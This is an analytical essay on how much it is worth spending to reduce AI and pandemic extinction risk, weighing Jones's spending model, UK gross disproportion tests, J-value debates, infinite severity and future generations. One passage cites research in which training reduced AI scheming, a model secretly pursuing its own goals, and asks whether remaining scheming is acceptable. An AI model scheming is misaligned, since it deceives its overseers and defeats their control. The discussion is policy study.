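The argument is plausible for pandemics but less so for AI, because it depends on the most effective measures being fairly cheap. Alignment research is cheap compared with the value of 330 million lives, but if it doesn't work, the most effective measure might be a long delay in building the most powerful systems. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new products and cures for diseases, and they count this among the burdens of a longtermist policy. If delay were the only safeguard that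 worked, the two governments could adopt very different policies.

### Jones's model of spending on AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses Covid-19 to approach the question of how much to spend on reducing AI risk, which he at first thought was too open-ended for standard economics. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans cut back economic activity enough to reduce GDP by nearly 4 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

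The analogy is only a starting point because, as Jones accepts, the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount to spend. In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues calculated that society would have been willing to give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44 per cent of people.

Jones then works out what a selfish person would pay. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. But money may not remove the whole risk. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a number of years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The risk they face at the end is

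**initial risk × [(1 − removable share) + removable share × (1 − effectiveness)^Y]**

The *removable share* is the part of the risk that unlimited spending could eliminate. *Effectiveness* is the fraction of the removable share that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. *Y* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Jones picks a baseline value for each input and a range for simulations.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
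|---|---|---|
| Initial risk | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Removable share | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Effectiveness | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Under the baseline assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best amount falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, or to 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Across 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table, the average is 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. The best policy is to spend at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and nothing in 33 per cent. In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*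 (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent a year can be justified in most cases.

The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate test multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the number of years and by the value of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, the best amount to spend is zero. At the baseline the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product would fall to 0.6 if spending were five times less effective, or to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent.

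However, the baseline result in the March 2025 version of the paper is inconsistent with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person, and removes a third of a 1 per cent risk. If removing all of that risk is worth $100,000, removing a third of it is worth about $33,000. Spending nothing would be better than paying $134,000 for a $33,000 benefit, so 15.8 per cent can't be the best budget in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

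The model appears to include ten years of spending in its calculation of the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If so, the number of years should drop out of the zero-spending test. The baseline product then becomes 0.3, and the best spending is zero. A rough recalculation over Jones's ranges suggests that some spending is worthwhile in only about one case in six.

Some spending still passes even the ordinary test if the initial risk is 5 per cent, at the lower end of the researchers' median estimates, because the corrected product is then 1.5. A British disproportion factor would strengthen the case for spending because it multiplies the benefit. Over ten years, a factor of ten cancels the correction. For a risk of 1 per cent, the gross disproportion test with a factor of ten would therefore require spending close to Jones's 15.8 per cent.

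### How much safety the money buys

These calculations depend on how much spending a given sum would reduce the probability of catastrophe, and this input has the least evidence behind it. In the chemical plant example, engineers can estimate a shut-off valve's effect from records of similar valves, but there are no comparable records for estimating how much AI safety research reduces the risk of extinction.

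Shulman and Thornley defend their assumption with a thought experiment, but it only restates the assumption in a form that is easier to picture. They imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in all the ways that people in 2025 were uncertain about, and suggest that their package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it is only about a twentieth of the total risk they estimate for the decade.

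Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk far less. The $400 billion package costs about 1.4 per cent of one year's American GDP, and on Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. That is a twentieth of the smallest reduction Shulman and Thornley expect and a hundredth of the one they think most likely. At $10 million per life, the benefit to Americans would be about $160 billion, so the package would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test but pass with a disproportion factor of three. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Jones considers only AI and most of the package is for pandemics. Neither is backed by data that could show the other to be wrong.

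When an input is this weak, the UK government tells officials to calculate its switching value, the point at which the decision would change. In each of the two examples, the switching value is the smallest reduction in risk that would make the spending compulsory.

| Measure and lives counted | Assumed reduction | Smallest reduction at a factor of 1 | Smallest reduction at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
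| £5 billion safeguard, everyone alive | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3.7 million | 1 in 37 million |
| £5 billion safeguard, UK residents | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 310,000 |
| $400 billion package, Americans | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 16,000 |

If everyone alive today counts and the factor is ten, the developer would have to install the £5 billion safeguard even if its designers had overestimated its effect 37 times over. Such a wide margin is also a problem, because nobody can measure a reduction of 1 in 37 million in the chance of an unprecedented event. A regulator could therefore demand almost any safeguard that probably does some good.

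If only UK residents count, the conclusion that the safeguard isn't required is much easier to overturn. With a disproportion factor of ten, the safeguard becomes compulsory if it is estimated to reduce the risk by 1 in 300,000 rather than 1 in a million. Two competent analysts could easily disagree by that much. Since the developer bears the burden of proof, it should probably lose if it can't rule out the larger reduction, but the law gives no rule for choosing between two guesses.

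Shulman and Thornley have a better answer for pandemics. One estimate put the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a chance of 1 per cent a year. Lowering this by a fifth, to 0.8 per cent, would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost. This argument still needs an estimate of how well the measures work, but it uses the observed frequency of past pandemics. There is no comparable record for the loss of control over AI.

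### Whether people would pay

The implied costs per person differ widely. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $120 a year for ten years. Spending one per cent of GDP would cost about $850 per person per year, and spending the 8.1 per cent average from Jones's simulations would cost nearly $6,900.

Shulman and Thornley think citizens would accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis because they would rarely have to pay much more than their own safety is worth to them. They expect voters to reject a policy based on overwhelming concern for future generations, which might mean cutting pensions and medical care, raising consumption taxes, or paying for underground colonies whose residents never leave. A government that tried such a policy would lose power before it could do much good.

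This makes sense for $120 a year but is less convincing for the larger sums, because people who accept a little less pay for a safer job have not agreed to a new tax. People did bear a loss of 4 per cent of GDP during Covid-19, but they could see the deaths happening, and much of the loss came from their own decisions to stay at home. Shulman and Thornley cite surveys in which many people judge human extinction to be uniquely bad, but those surveys asked for moral judgements and are weak evidence of how much anyone would pay.

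Even a policy that is in nearly everyone's interest may not attract much support. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, explains why in a lecture on the economics of human extinction, *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Survival is a global public good, so each country has reason to hope that others will pay for it. The costs come early and fall on identifiable people, while success means nothing happens, so it is difficult for a government to take credit. A voter also gains almost nothing from studying the subject, since one vote has little influence on a global problem.

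Leigh relied partly on Jones, and described 8 per cent of GDP as the result of the baseline calculation, though it is the average of the simulations. Leigh did not propose a particular budget, but suggested that Australia become excellent at one narrower task, such as biosecurity or evaluating AI systems, and contribute that to an international effort.

Under the British duty, the company that creates the risk has to pay for the safeguard, whether or not it can afford to, so voters don't have to approve the spending in a budget. A developer that could not find £5 billion for a legally required safeguard would have to stop the work that made it necessary. At a disproportion factor of ten, with everyone counted, the same would be true of a safeguard costing £186 billion.

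## Is there a limit to what it can be worth paying to avoid extinction?

HSE values each death averted at £2,264,000, so a measure that saved all 8.2 billion people from certain extinction would have a safety benefit of £18.6 quadrillion. World output is very roughly £90 trillion a year, and world wealth is perhaps £400 trillion. The benefit is about 200 times the first figure and more than 40 times the second. Applying a British value to poorer countries is only part of the reason it is so large, since the same calculation for the UK's 69 million people alone gives £156 trillion, around fifty years of national output.

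Nobody can pay such sums, so they can't be what anyone is willing to pay. But the £18.6 billion benefit of a one-in-a-million cut in the risk comes from the same multiplication, and it's not obvious whether this objection rules out that figure too.

### Why the value of small risks does not scale up

The VPF rests on thin evidence, even for the small risks it is meant for. *Pitfalls in the application of utility functions to the valuation of human life* (Thomas and Vaughan, 2015) traces the British figure to a 1997 survey of 167 people.

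At HSE's rate, a person would pay about £23 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, £226,400 to remove a one-in-ten chance, and £2,264,000 to avoid certain death. Few people could raise that last sum, and long before they reached it, each extra pound would be harder to give up. The first £23 might mean skipping a restaurant meal, but the last few thousand pounds would have to come from money for food and rent.

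There is no such limit on what people demand for bearing a risk. *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"* (Thomas and Jones, 2011; this is Roger Jones, not the economist Charles Jones) gives a textbook example in which an insurer charges 1.04 times the expected payout to insure 100,000, but 12.48 times to insure 5 million. The premium is 600 times larger for a sum 50 times larger.

What people pay for protection can also rise faster than the expected loss. In another of Thomas and Jones's examples, a £10 billion company faces either a 1 in 100 chance of losing £0.95 billion or a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £9.5 billion. Either way, the expected loss is £9.5 million. The company would pay up to 1.04 times that to remove the risk of the smaller loss, and up to 3.8 times, or £36 million, to remove the risk of the larger one, which would nearly wipe it out. It could never pay more than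 the £10 billion it has, however large the multiple.

A simple model of extinction shows where the limit begins to matter. Suppose that average consumption is 100 times the level at which being alive is no better than extinction. Suppose also that utility, the satisfaction people get from consumption, is the logarithm of consumption, so that every halving of consumption costs the same amount of utility. People can remove a probability *p* of immediate extinction by giving up a fixed share of their consumption every year from then on. The most they should give up is the share that makes these two sides equal:

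**ln(100 × (1 − share)) = (1 − p) × ln(100)**

The left side is their utility if they pay and certainly survive. The right side is their expected utility if they keep their money and take the risk, with extinction counting as zero. Solving for the share gives

**share = 1 − 100^(−p)**

For small risks this is very close to 4.6 × p, because the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6.

| Chance of extinction removed | Share of consumption worth giving up | Share from multiplying up a small risk |
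|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00046% | 0.00046% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% | 46% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 230% |
| Certain | 99% | 460% |

Multiplication is accurate up to a risk of about 1 in 100, too high at 1 in 10, and impossible at 1 in 2.

So the £18.6 billion figure still holds. If the world consumes its whole £90 trillion each year, 0.00046 per cent of that is £414 million a year, which is worth £13.8 billion today at a discount rate of 3 per cent. This is close to the formula's answer, though it comes from quite different assumptions.

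A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk can be worth more than a millionth of the world's £400 trillion of wealth, or £400 million. In the model, people would give up 99 per cent of their consumption to escape certain extinction. To escape a one-in-a-million chance of it, they would give up 4.6 millionths of their consumption, rather than the 0.99 millionths that scaling in proportion would suggest, because the first pounds are by far the easiest to give up.

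The model also gives a reason for the disproportion factor to rise with the initial risk, as HSE wants it to. If people pay for a safeguard out of future consumption, the payments cost them nothing in the futures where they die anyway. A small cut in risk is therefore worth more the less likely they are to survive, by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − initial risk). But this factor is only 1.11 when the initial risk of extinction is 10 per cent. The initial risk would have to be 90 per cent to justify a factor of ten.

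### A ceiling on the share of utility

In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) showed that anyone who maximises expected utility (the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities) can sacrifice only a limited percentage of utility to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. This limit falls in proportion to the probability of the catastrophe.

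If extinction has a utility of 0 and life as it is has a utility of 1, a 10 per cent chance of extinction lowers expected utility by 0.1, so removing that chance can't be worth more than 10 per cent of utility. How much money that is depends on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, it is 37 per cent of consumption, as in the table. If each pound added as much utility as the one before, it would be about 10 per cent.

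Ayres and Sandilya regarded the ceiling as a defect of expected-utility theory. They warned that it can lead to policies that fail to prevent catastrophes that could have been avoided fairly cheaply, and that it pushes cautious and reckless decision-makers towards the same choices. They considered some alternatives more flexible, such as prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, in which people often overweight small probabilities.

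This may not be a defect. People who give up more than a millionth of utility for protection against a one-in-a-million catastrophe lose more than they can expect to gain, even if the sacrifice looks small beside the catastrophe. Prospect theory describes that behaviour but doesn't show that a regulator should copy it. The warning has more force where nobody trusts the probability, because the ceiling is proportional to the probability and any error in the estimate carries over.

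### The dispute over the J-value

Philip Thomas and other engineers at City University, London, looked for a different kind of limit, on how cautious anyone can reasonably be, as part of their J-value method (J for judgement). The method balances what people spend on safety against the life expectancy they gain, as Thomas and Waddington explain in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* (2019). J is the actual cost of a measure divided by the most it is reasonable to spend on it, and a measure with a J above 1 should not go ahead.

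The method uses a life-quality index, which in its early form is life expectancy multiplied by income raised to a small power, about 1/7. For small changes, this makes it worth giving up 7 per cent of income to live 1 per cent longer. Here too, the small-change rule fails when scaled up, since it implies that people should pay seven times their income to double their life expectancy. The index itself gives a maximum of 99.2 per cent of their income.

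For losses other than deaths, the engineers added risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as a person or organisation gets richer. At 0, every pound is worth the same; at 1, utility is logarithmic; and above 1, utility levels off towards a maximum. Their main example is an organisation with £10 billion of assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing £5 billion. The expected loss is £5 million. Avoiding the risk is worth £6.9 million to the organisation if its risk aversion is 1, and £10 million if it is 2. Spackman's *Review of the J-value literature* (2009), which HSE commissioned, accepted these figures and called the multipliers fairly modest.

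The engineers ran into trouble when they asked how high risk aversion can go. They measured how strongly an organisation would want to invest in a safety system by dividing the utility the system would add by the utility of the organisation's starting assets. When an accident would destroy 95 per cent of the assets, this ratio rises with risk aversion to a peak and then falls. They called the peak the *permission point* and took the risk aversion there to be the level that a rational decision-maker applies. Once risk aversion passes about 1.2, the ratio is practically zero, which they called the *point of indiscriminate decision*. They wrote that a decision-maker there "will see all his options through a thick fog" and can't tell good from bad.

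If this were right, it would limit how large a multiplier caution can justify. The engineers found that using an average risk aversion of 0.65 for individuals roughly halved their usual £2.5 million value of a life. They tentatively concluded that the £2.5 million already included a gross disproportion factor of about two, but said this needed further study.

Spackman objected that the ratio is meaningless because only differences in utility have meaning. Zero utility does not mean "no welfare", just as 0°C does not mean "no heat", so dividing by the utility of the starting assets is like calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C. Spackman gave the example of someone with £10 million and a risk aversion of 1.5 who loses half the money. The loss is 0.013 per cent of the starting utility if money is measured in pounds, but 19 per cent if it is measured in millions of pounds, and the inability to choose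 disappears. Spackman also thought 1.5 was an ordinary level of risk aversion, so the theory would leave ordinary people unable to choose.

Thomas and Jones replied that they had divided by a difference after all, namely the utility of the starting assets minus the utility of £1 or of no money. Changing the scale of utility multiplies both differences by the same number, which cancels out. They argued that the unit should be the smallest sum whose gain or loss people notice, which they put at about £1 in Britain.

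The engineers are right that a ratio of two differences has a meaning. But choosing £1 as the reference point causes most of the confusion, and a decision-maker doesn't need the ratio. Dividing by a positive number can't turn a good investment into a bad one. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the £10 billion organisation should still pay up to £8.3 million for protection, as the engineers' own multipliers imply. Neither the permission point nor the point of indiscriminate decision limits what safety is worth.

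Ayres and Sandilya's ceiling can avoid Spackman's objection, at least for extinction. It compares the utility lost by paying with the difference in utility between survival and extinction, which is one of the outcomes at stake rather than an arbitrary sum of money, though someone still has to judge how much better survival is.

### From modest to near-total sacrifice

That judgement and the curvature of the utility function together determine how much of its income a society should give up. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, studied how much a benevolent planner would pay to make transformative AI safe. Transformative AI here means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their baseline, such AI makes the economy grow by 30 per cent a year and the planner discounts future utility at 3 per cent.

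With logarithmic utility, they find that the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year for ever to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. In Charles Jones's model, by comparison, people pay 15.8 per cent for ten years. Even for a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction, followed by a 1 per cent chance fifty years later, the planner would give up 25 per cent.

Their result follows from the simple model with a term added for growth:

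**share = 1 − exp(−p × [ln(consumption ÷ survival threshold) + growth rate ÷ discount rate])**

The survival threshold is the consumption below which a person dies, and Growiec and Prettner give life at the threshold the same utility as death. Their results fit a starting consumption of 47,000 times the threshold, so someone who now lives on $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. The natural logarithm of 47,000 is 10.8 and the growth term is 30 ÷ 3 = 10. A tenth of their sum is 2.08, so the fraction of consumption left is exp(−2.08), or 12.5 per cent.

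Both terms are open to question. If growth stays at 1.75 per cent a year, the rate Growiec and Prettner use for a world without an AI takeover, the share falls from 87.5 to 68 per cent. If the threshold is also a hundredth of today's consumption, the share falls to 40 per cent.

Curvature makes an even bigger difference. Growiec and Prettner calculate shares only for logarithmic utility, but say that with more curvature the planner would either give up almost everything or refuse to build the AI. They also calculate the greatest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept for 30 per cent growth. It is 45 per cent with logarithmic utility, but 0.28 per cent with a risk aversion of 1.5, their preferred value. When risk aversion is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so people who are already close to it would gain little from becoming richer and would lose nearly everything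 through extinction.

The table compares these results with the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 10 per cent chance of extinction, in a model without growth.

| Risk aversion | Greatest risk worth running for 30% growth (Growiec and Prettner) | Share given up, threshold fixed at 1/100 of consumption | Share given up, threshold set to match payments for small risks |
|---|---|---|---|
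| 1 | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 72% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 91% | 35% |

The third column shows that more curvature raises the sacrifice worth making from large to nearly total. The last column allows a check against how people actually behave. At a risk aversion of 1.5, with Growiec and Prettner's threshold, people facing a small risk of death should act as if survival were worth more than 14,000 years of consumption. Jones's baseline, which is based on what Americans actually pay for safety, is 180 years. If the threshold is adjusted so that each version of the model gives 180 years, the answers move close together and their order reverses. More curvature then implies a smaller sacrifice, because its main effect is to make large sacrifices hurt more.

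On this evidence, avoiding a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worth perhaps 40 per cent of consumption, which is well short of everything. But the evidence covers only people's concern for their own lives. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept more risk to themselves than to humanity, since others can have children and carry on after one person dies. They also warn that the curvature that describes how people spread consumption over time may not describe their attitude to extinction.

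### When a cost becomes disproportionate

If survival has a finite value, a large enough cost is grossly disproportionate whenever the reduction in risk is smaller than

**sacrifice ÷ (disproportion factor × value of survival)**

For small reductions in the chance of extinction, survival can be valued at the earlier figure of £18.6 quadrillion, because the figure is used only as a rate and nobody has to pay the total. With a factor of ten, a safeguard that costs £1 trillion then fails the test if it lowers the chance of extinction by less than about 1 in 186,000. A regulator might value survival a thousand times more, perhaps because of the generations who would otherwise never exist. That would lower the threshold to about 1 in 186 million, but there would still be a threshold. A ceiling on value also limits what tiny chances can justify, though *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous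 Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every way of handling such chances has an unpalatable consequence.

For large reductions in extinction risk, the disproportion factor matters more than it did for the £5 billion safeguard. In the simple model, removing a 10 per cent chance of extinction is worth 37 per cent of consumption, so at a factor of one, a safeguard that takes half of all consumption costs too much. At a factor of three, the limit is 111 per cent of consumption, so the world would still have a duty to weigh the cost but would have to accept any cost it could physically bear. At a factor of ten, the same is true of any safeguard that removes more than about a 2.3 per cent chance of extinction.

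The limit on wealth does not by itself keep the test working. If survival were worth infinitely more than anything money can buy, the test would justify spending the whole £400 trillion on the slightest cut in risk. One change to Growiec and Prettner's assumptions produces such a value. They note that if the planner doesn't discount the future at all, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, while one that ends at any date, however distant, does not.

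## Can any finite cost be grossly disproportionate when extinction is at stake?

If survival has infinite value, the gross disproportion test stops limiting what anyone has to spend. A developer may refuse a safeguard only if

**sacrifice > disproportion factor × risk reduction × value of survival**

The £5 billion safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. A millionth of infinity is still infinity, so the right side is infinite and no finite cost can exceed it, whether £5 billion or £5 trillion. The result is the same if the risk reduction is one in a trillion, or if the factor is 1 instead of 10. The developer can justify omitting the safeguard only by showing that it doesn't reduce the risk at all.

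*Journey to ALARP*, a UK Ministry of Defence slide presentation for its safety managers, uses disproportion factors from 1 for broadly acceptable risks to 10 for unacceptable ones. In its example, preventing an accident that could kill two people is worth £80,000 over the equipment's remaining life, so the managers have to spend up to £80,000 at a factor of 1 and up to £800,000 at a factor of 10. If the value per death were infinite, neither limit would exist, and the risk's classification would make no difference to how much they had to spend.

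### From "reasonably practicable" to "practicable"

British safety law has stricter duties than the one in *Edwards*. MOD sets them out as a hierarchy:

- An *absolute* duty, which statutes express with "shall" or "shall not", obliges someone to do or not do a thing without qualification.
- A duty to do what is *practicable* requires whatever is possible with current knowledge and invention, "regardless of the cost".
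- A duty to do what is *reasonably practicable* is less strict, because cost counts.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) says inspectors apply the same three tests. If the safety benefit is infinite, a duty to do what is reasonably practicable becomes a duty to do what is practicable. Cost no longer matters, but a developer still doesn't have to install a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

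Even an absolute duty need not require eliminating all risk. The European Commission once took the UK to the European Court of Justice, arguing that employers' duty under European law was absolute and that the words "reasonably practicable" weakened it. *Reasonable practicability*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that the Commission, which lost the case, accepted that the absolute duty it wanted would not oblige employers to provide a workplace with zero risk. HSE defended the British wording by pointing out that some other member states write their laws in absolute terms and leave the courts to apply them flexibly.

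For an AI developer, though, a duty to do everything practicable could be almost as strict as a ban, because the developer can always choose not to deploy a system. If preventing extinction has infinite value, the duty requires withholding the system whenever that lowers the chance of extinction by any amount, at least if withholding it carries no extinction risk of its own.

### Infinite severity

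Feakins, Habli and Morgan, three researchers at the University of York, come close to arguing for this result. They study safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that if deploying a model had even a negligible chance of causing existential catastrophe or total disempowerment, the severity "would appear to be infinite". The full argument would run:

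1. The benefit of a safeguard is the fall in the probability of a harm multiplied by the severity of the harm.
2. Extinction is infinitely severe.
3. Deploying the system has some chance of causing extinction, and the safeguard lowers it.
4. The benefit is therefore infinite, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to it.

Feakins and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They call infinite severity a conundrum but think ALARP eases it, because whoever is responsible for a risk may deploy the system despite the remaining risk once further reductions would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a new training method reduced scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that a developer might accept the scheming that remains.

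This works only if severity is finite. If it is infinite, removing the last 1 per cent is also an infinite improvement, so no finite cost to the developer is ever grossly disproportionate. ALARP can't ease the problem, because it relies on the gross disproportion test to limit what the developer must spend.

On a more charitable reading, developers should not do this multiplication at all. Inspectors usually rely on good practice instead, which doesn't require a figure for severity. But Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks other industries' established standards. HSE also warns that, for hazards that could harm many people at once, good practice may not be enough if it doesn't fully cover the circumstances. For such hazards, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure. That is a reason to demand a great deal of developers,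 but cost is still part of the decision.

The weakest premise is that extinction is infinitely severe. Feakins and colleagues support it only by citing the scale of the harm, and the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a vast but finite harm.

Infinite severity also makes the formula useless for choosing between safeguards. Suppose one safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 and another lowers it by 1 in a billion. Any regulator who could have only one would want the stronger, but the formula ranks them equally because both benefits are infinite, even if the weaker safeguard costs a million times more. Tossing a coin to decide whether to install the stronger safeguard would also rank equally with installing it, because half of an infinite expected benefit is still infinite.

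A regulator could avoid this by comparing the probabilities directly, always choosing the largest cut in extinction risk and using cost only to break ties. But this rule would put an extra one-in-a-trillion cut in the chance of extinction ahead of a measure certain to save a million people, which few people who call extinction infinitely bad would accept.

### People who are not yet born

A different argument uses finite numbers. Extinction would end all present lives and prevent all future ones. If each future life counts as much as a present one, and there could be enormously many of them, the benefit of a small cut in risk may exceed any sum anyone could pay.

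The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for looking beyond the immediate deaths. In Thorstad's (2023) retelling in *High risk, low reward*, Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone, and judged the second many times worse. If only people alive today count, the second war is just 1 per cent worse, because it adds 82 million deaths to about 8.1 billion. Parfit's judgement makes sense only if the survivors matter for what they make possible, including rebuilding civilisation and having descendants.

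Parfit's comparison doesn't show how much that future is worth, or even that the missing lives are what matter. Extinction would also leave humanity's projects unfinished and end every culture, science and art. Someone who thinks people who never exist can't lose anything could still agree with Parfit for those reasons.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, estimated how many future lives extinction could prevent in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10^16 (ten million billion) future lives. If humanity's successors spread through space and most minds run on computers, Bostrom's lower bound is 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of a century each.

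At HSE's £2,264,000 per life, the one-in-a-million safeguard has a benefit of about £23 quadrillion even with the smaller number, more than fifty times the world's wealth. But the benefit is finite, so some risk reductions remain too small to justify a given cost. The table gives the smallest reduction that would make a £1 trillion safeguard compulsory.

| Lives at stake | Value of survival | Smallest reduction at a factor of 1 | Smallest reduction at a factor of 10 |
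|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (people alive today) | £1.9 × 10^16 | 1 in 18,600 | 1 in 186,000 |
| 10^16 | £2.3 × 10^22 | 1 in 23 billion | 1 in 230 billion |
| 10^52 | £2.3 × 10^58 | 1 in 2.3 × 10^46 | 1 in 2.3 × 10^47 |
| No finite number | Infinite | Any reduction | Any reduction |

In every row but the last, the disproportion factor still makes a tenfold difference, and a safeguard that does more good has a larger benefit. A very large finite value therefore does not logically make the test collapse, though in practice it may come close. The developer bears the burden of proof, and would lose almost every case because nobody could show that a safeguard's effect was smaller than 1 in 2.3 × 10^47.

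British guidance gives only limited support for counting future people in this way. ONR expects nuclear firms "to protect future generations as effectively as the present one". In context, this applies to projects that last so long that different populations live with the risk, and ONR wants firms to assess the whole period. It also typically rejects the argument that decommissioning should be delayed because discounting makes later costs look smaller.

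That protects whoever lives near the site in 2120 from harm, but it doesn't give anyone a claim to be born, and after extinction there would be no neighbours to protect. An advocate for future people might reply that a regulator who cares whether people in 2120 get cancer should also care whether there are any people in 2120. That is a reasonable moral argument, but it isn't in ONR's guide.

Discounting could also greatly reduce the weight given to future lives. If the population stays at 8.2 billion and people live for about 80 years, roughly 100 million are born each year. At the 1.5 per cent a year that HSE uses for health and safety benefits, all future births, continuing forever, would count for about as much as 7 billion lives today. Including future people would then less than double the safety benefit. But at the same rate, a death in 300 years counts for about a ninetieth of a death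 now, which is hard to reconcile with equal protection for future generations. Compared with counting Bostrom's 10^16 lives in full, discounting lowers the number of future lives by a factor of more than a million, while the dispute about the disproportion factor concerns a factor of ten.

### When high risk shrinks the future

Bostrom's figures show how long humanity could last, not how long it probably will. Thorstad argues that people who believe the risk of extinction is very high should expect humanity's future to be short, and so should value reducing that risk less than they usually do.

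The simplest version of the argument uses a model by Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, and every century has the same chance of extinction. The expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is then

**(1 − risk per century) ÷ risk per century**

At a risk of 20 per cent this is four centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is 999. A safeguard that lowers the risk in this century only, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before, is worth

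**fall in this century's risk ÷ risk per century**

Eliminating a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or one century, and eliminating a 2 per cent risk is worth the same. Harris (2023) explains in *Summary* that when the risk is higher, there is more risk to remove but less future to save.

A century with today's population contains about 10 billion lives of 80 years, worth about £23 quadrillion at HSE's figure. If the continuing risk is 20 per cent a century, the one-in-a-million safeguard is worth about £116 billion, six times its value when only people alive today count. At a factor of ten, a developer would have to spend up to £1.2 trillion on it. If the continuing risk is 0.1 per cent a century, the same safeguard is worth about £23 trillion.

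Thorstad looks for assumptions that would make reducing the risk astronomically valuable even for someone who thinks the risk is high. Even if a century's value increases with the square of its distance from today, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 centuries. Without that growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century. Eliminating all risk for ever would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do so.

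The most promising assumption is that humanity is in a "time of perils", with risk high for a few centuries and very low afterwards. The table gives Thorstad's values, in centuries, for cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
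| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Values are high only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad is sceptical that both will happen. He thinks one of the best arguments that they will comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk falls towards zero. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction think it comes mainly from new technology.

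Thorstad explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Larks, a reader commenting on Harris's summary, objects that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another reader, titotal, calculates that an AI system that permanently halved the risk from 20 to 10 per cent a century would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine, which is good but far from astronomical. In reply, Wei Dai doubts that a risk of 10 per cent a century could last for ever, because an advanced civilisation could build defences against every known threat and would face no surprises from new technologies.

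The omission matters a great deal for a safeguard on advanced AI, because the safeguard's success or failure might determine the risk in every later century. Thorstad's argument is strongest against anyone who predicts a high risk for many centuries and also claims that a single safeguard will save trillions of lives.

Thorstad's critics, including a commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to him, also say he neglects uncertainty about the continuing risk, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent a century and a 5 per cent chance that it drops to 0.01 per cent after this century. Surviving this century then secures an expected 505 centuries, almost all of them from the unlikely drop in risk, compared with five if the risk certainly stays at 20 per cent.

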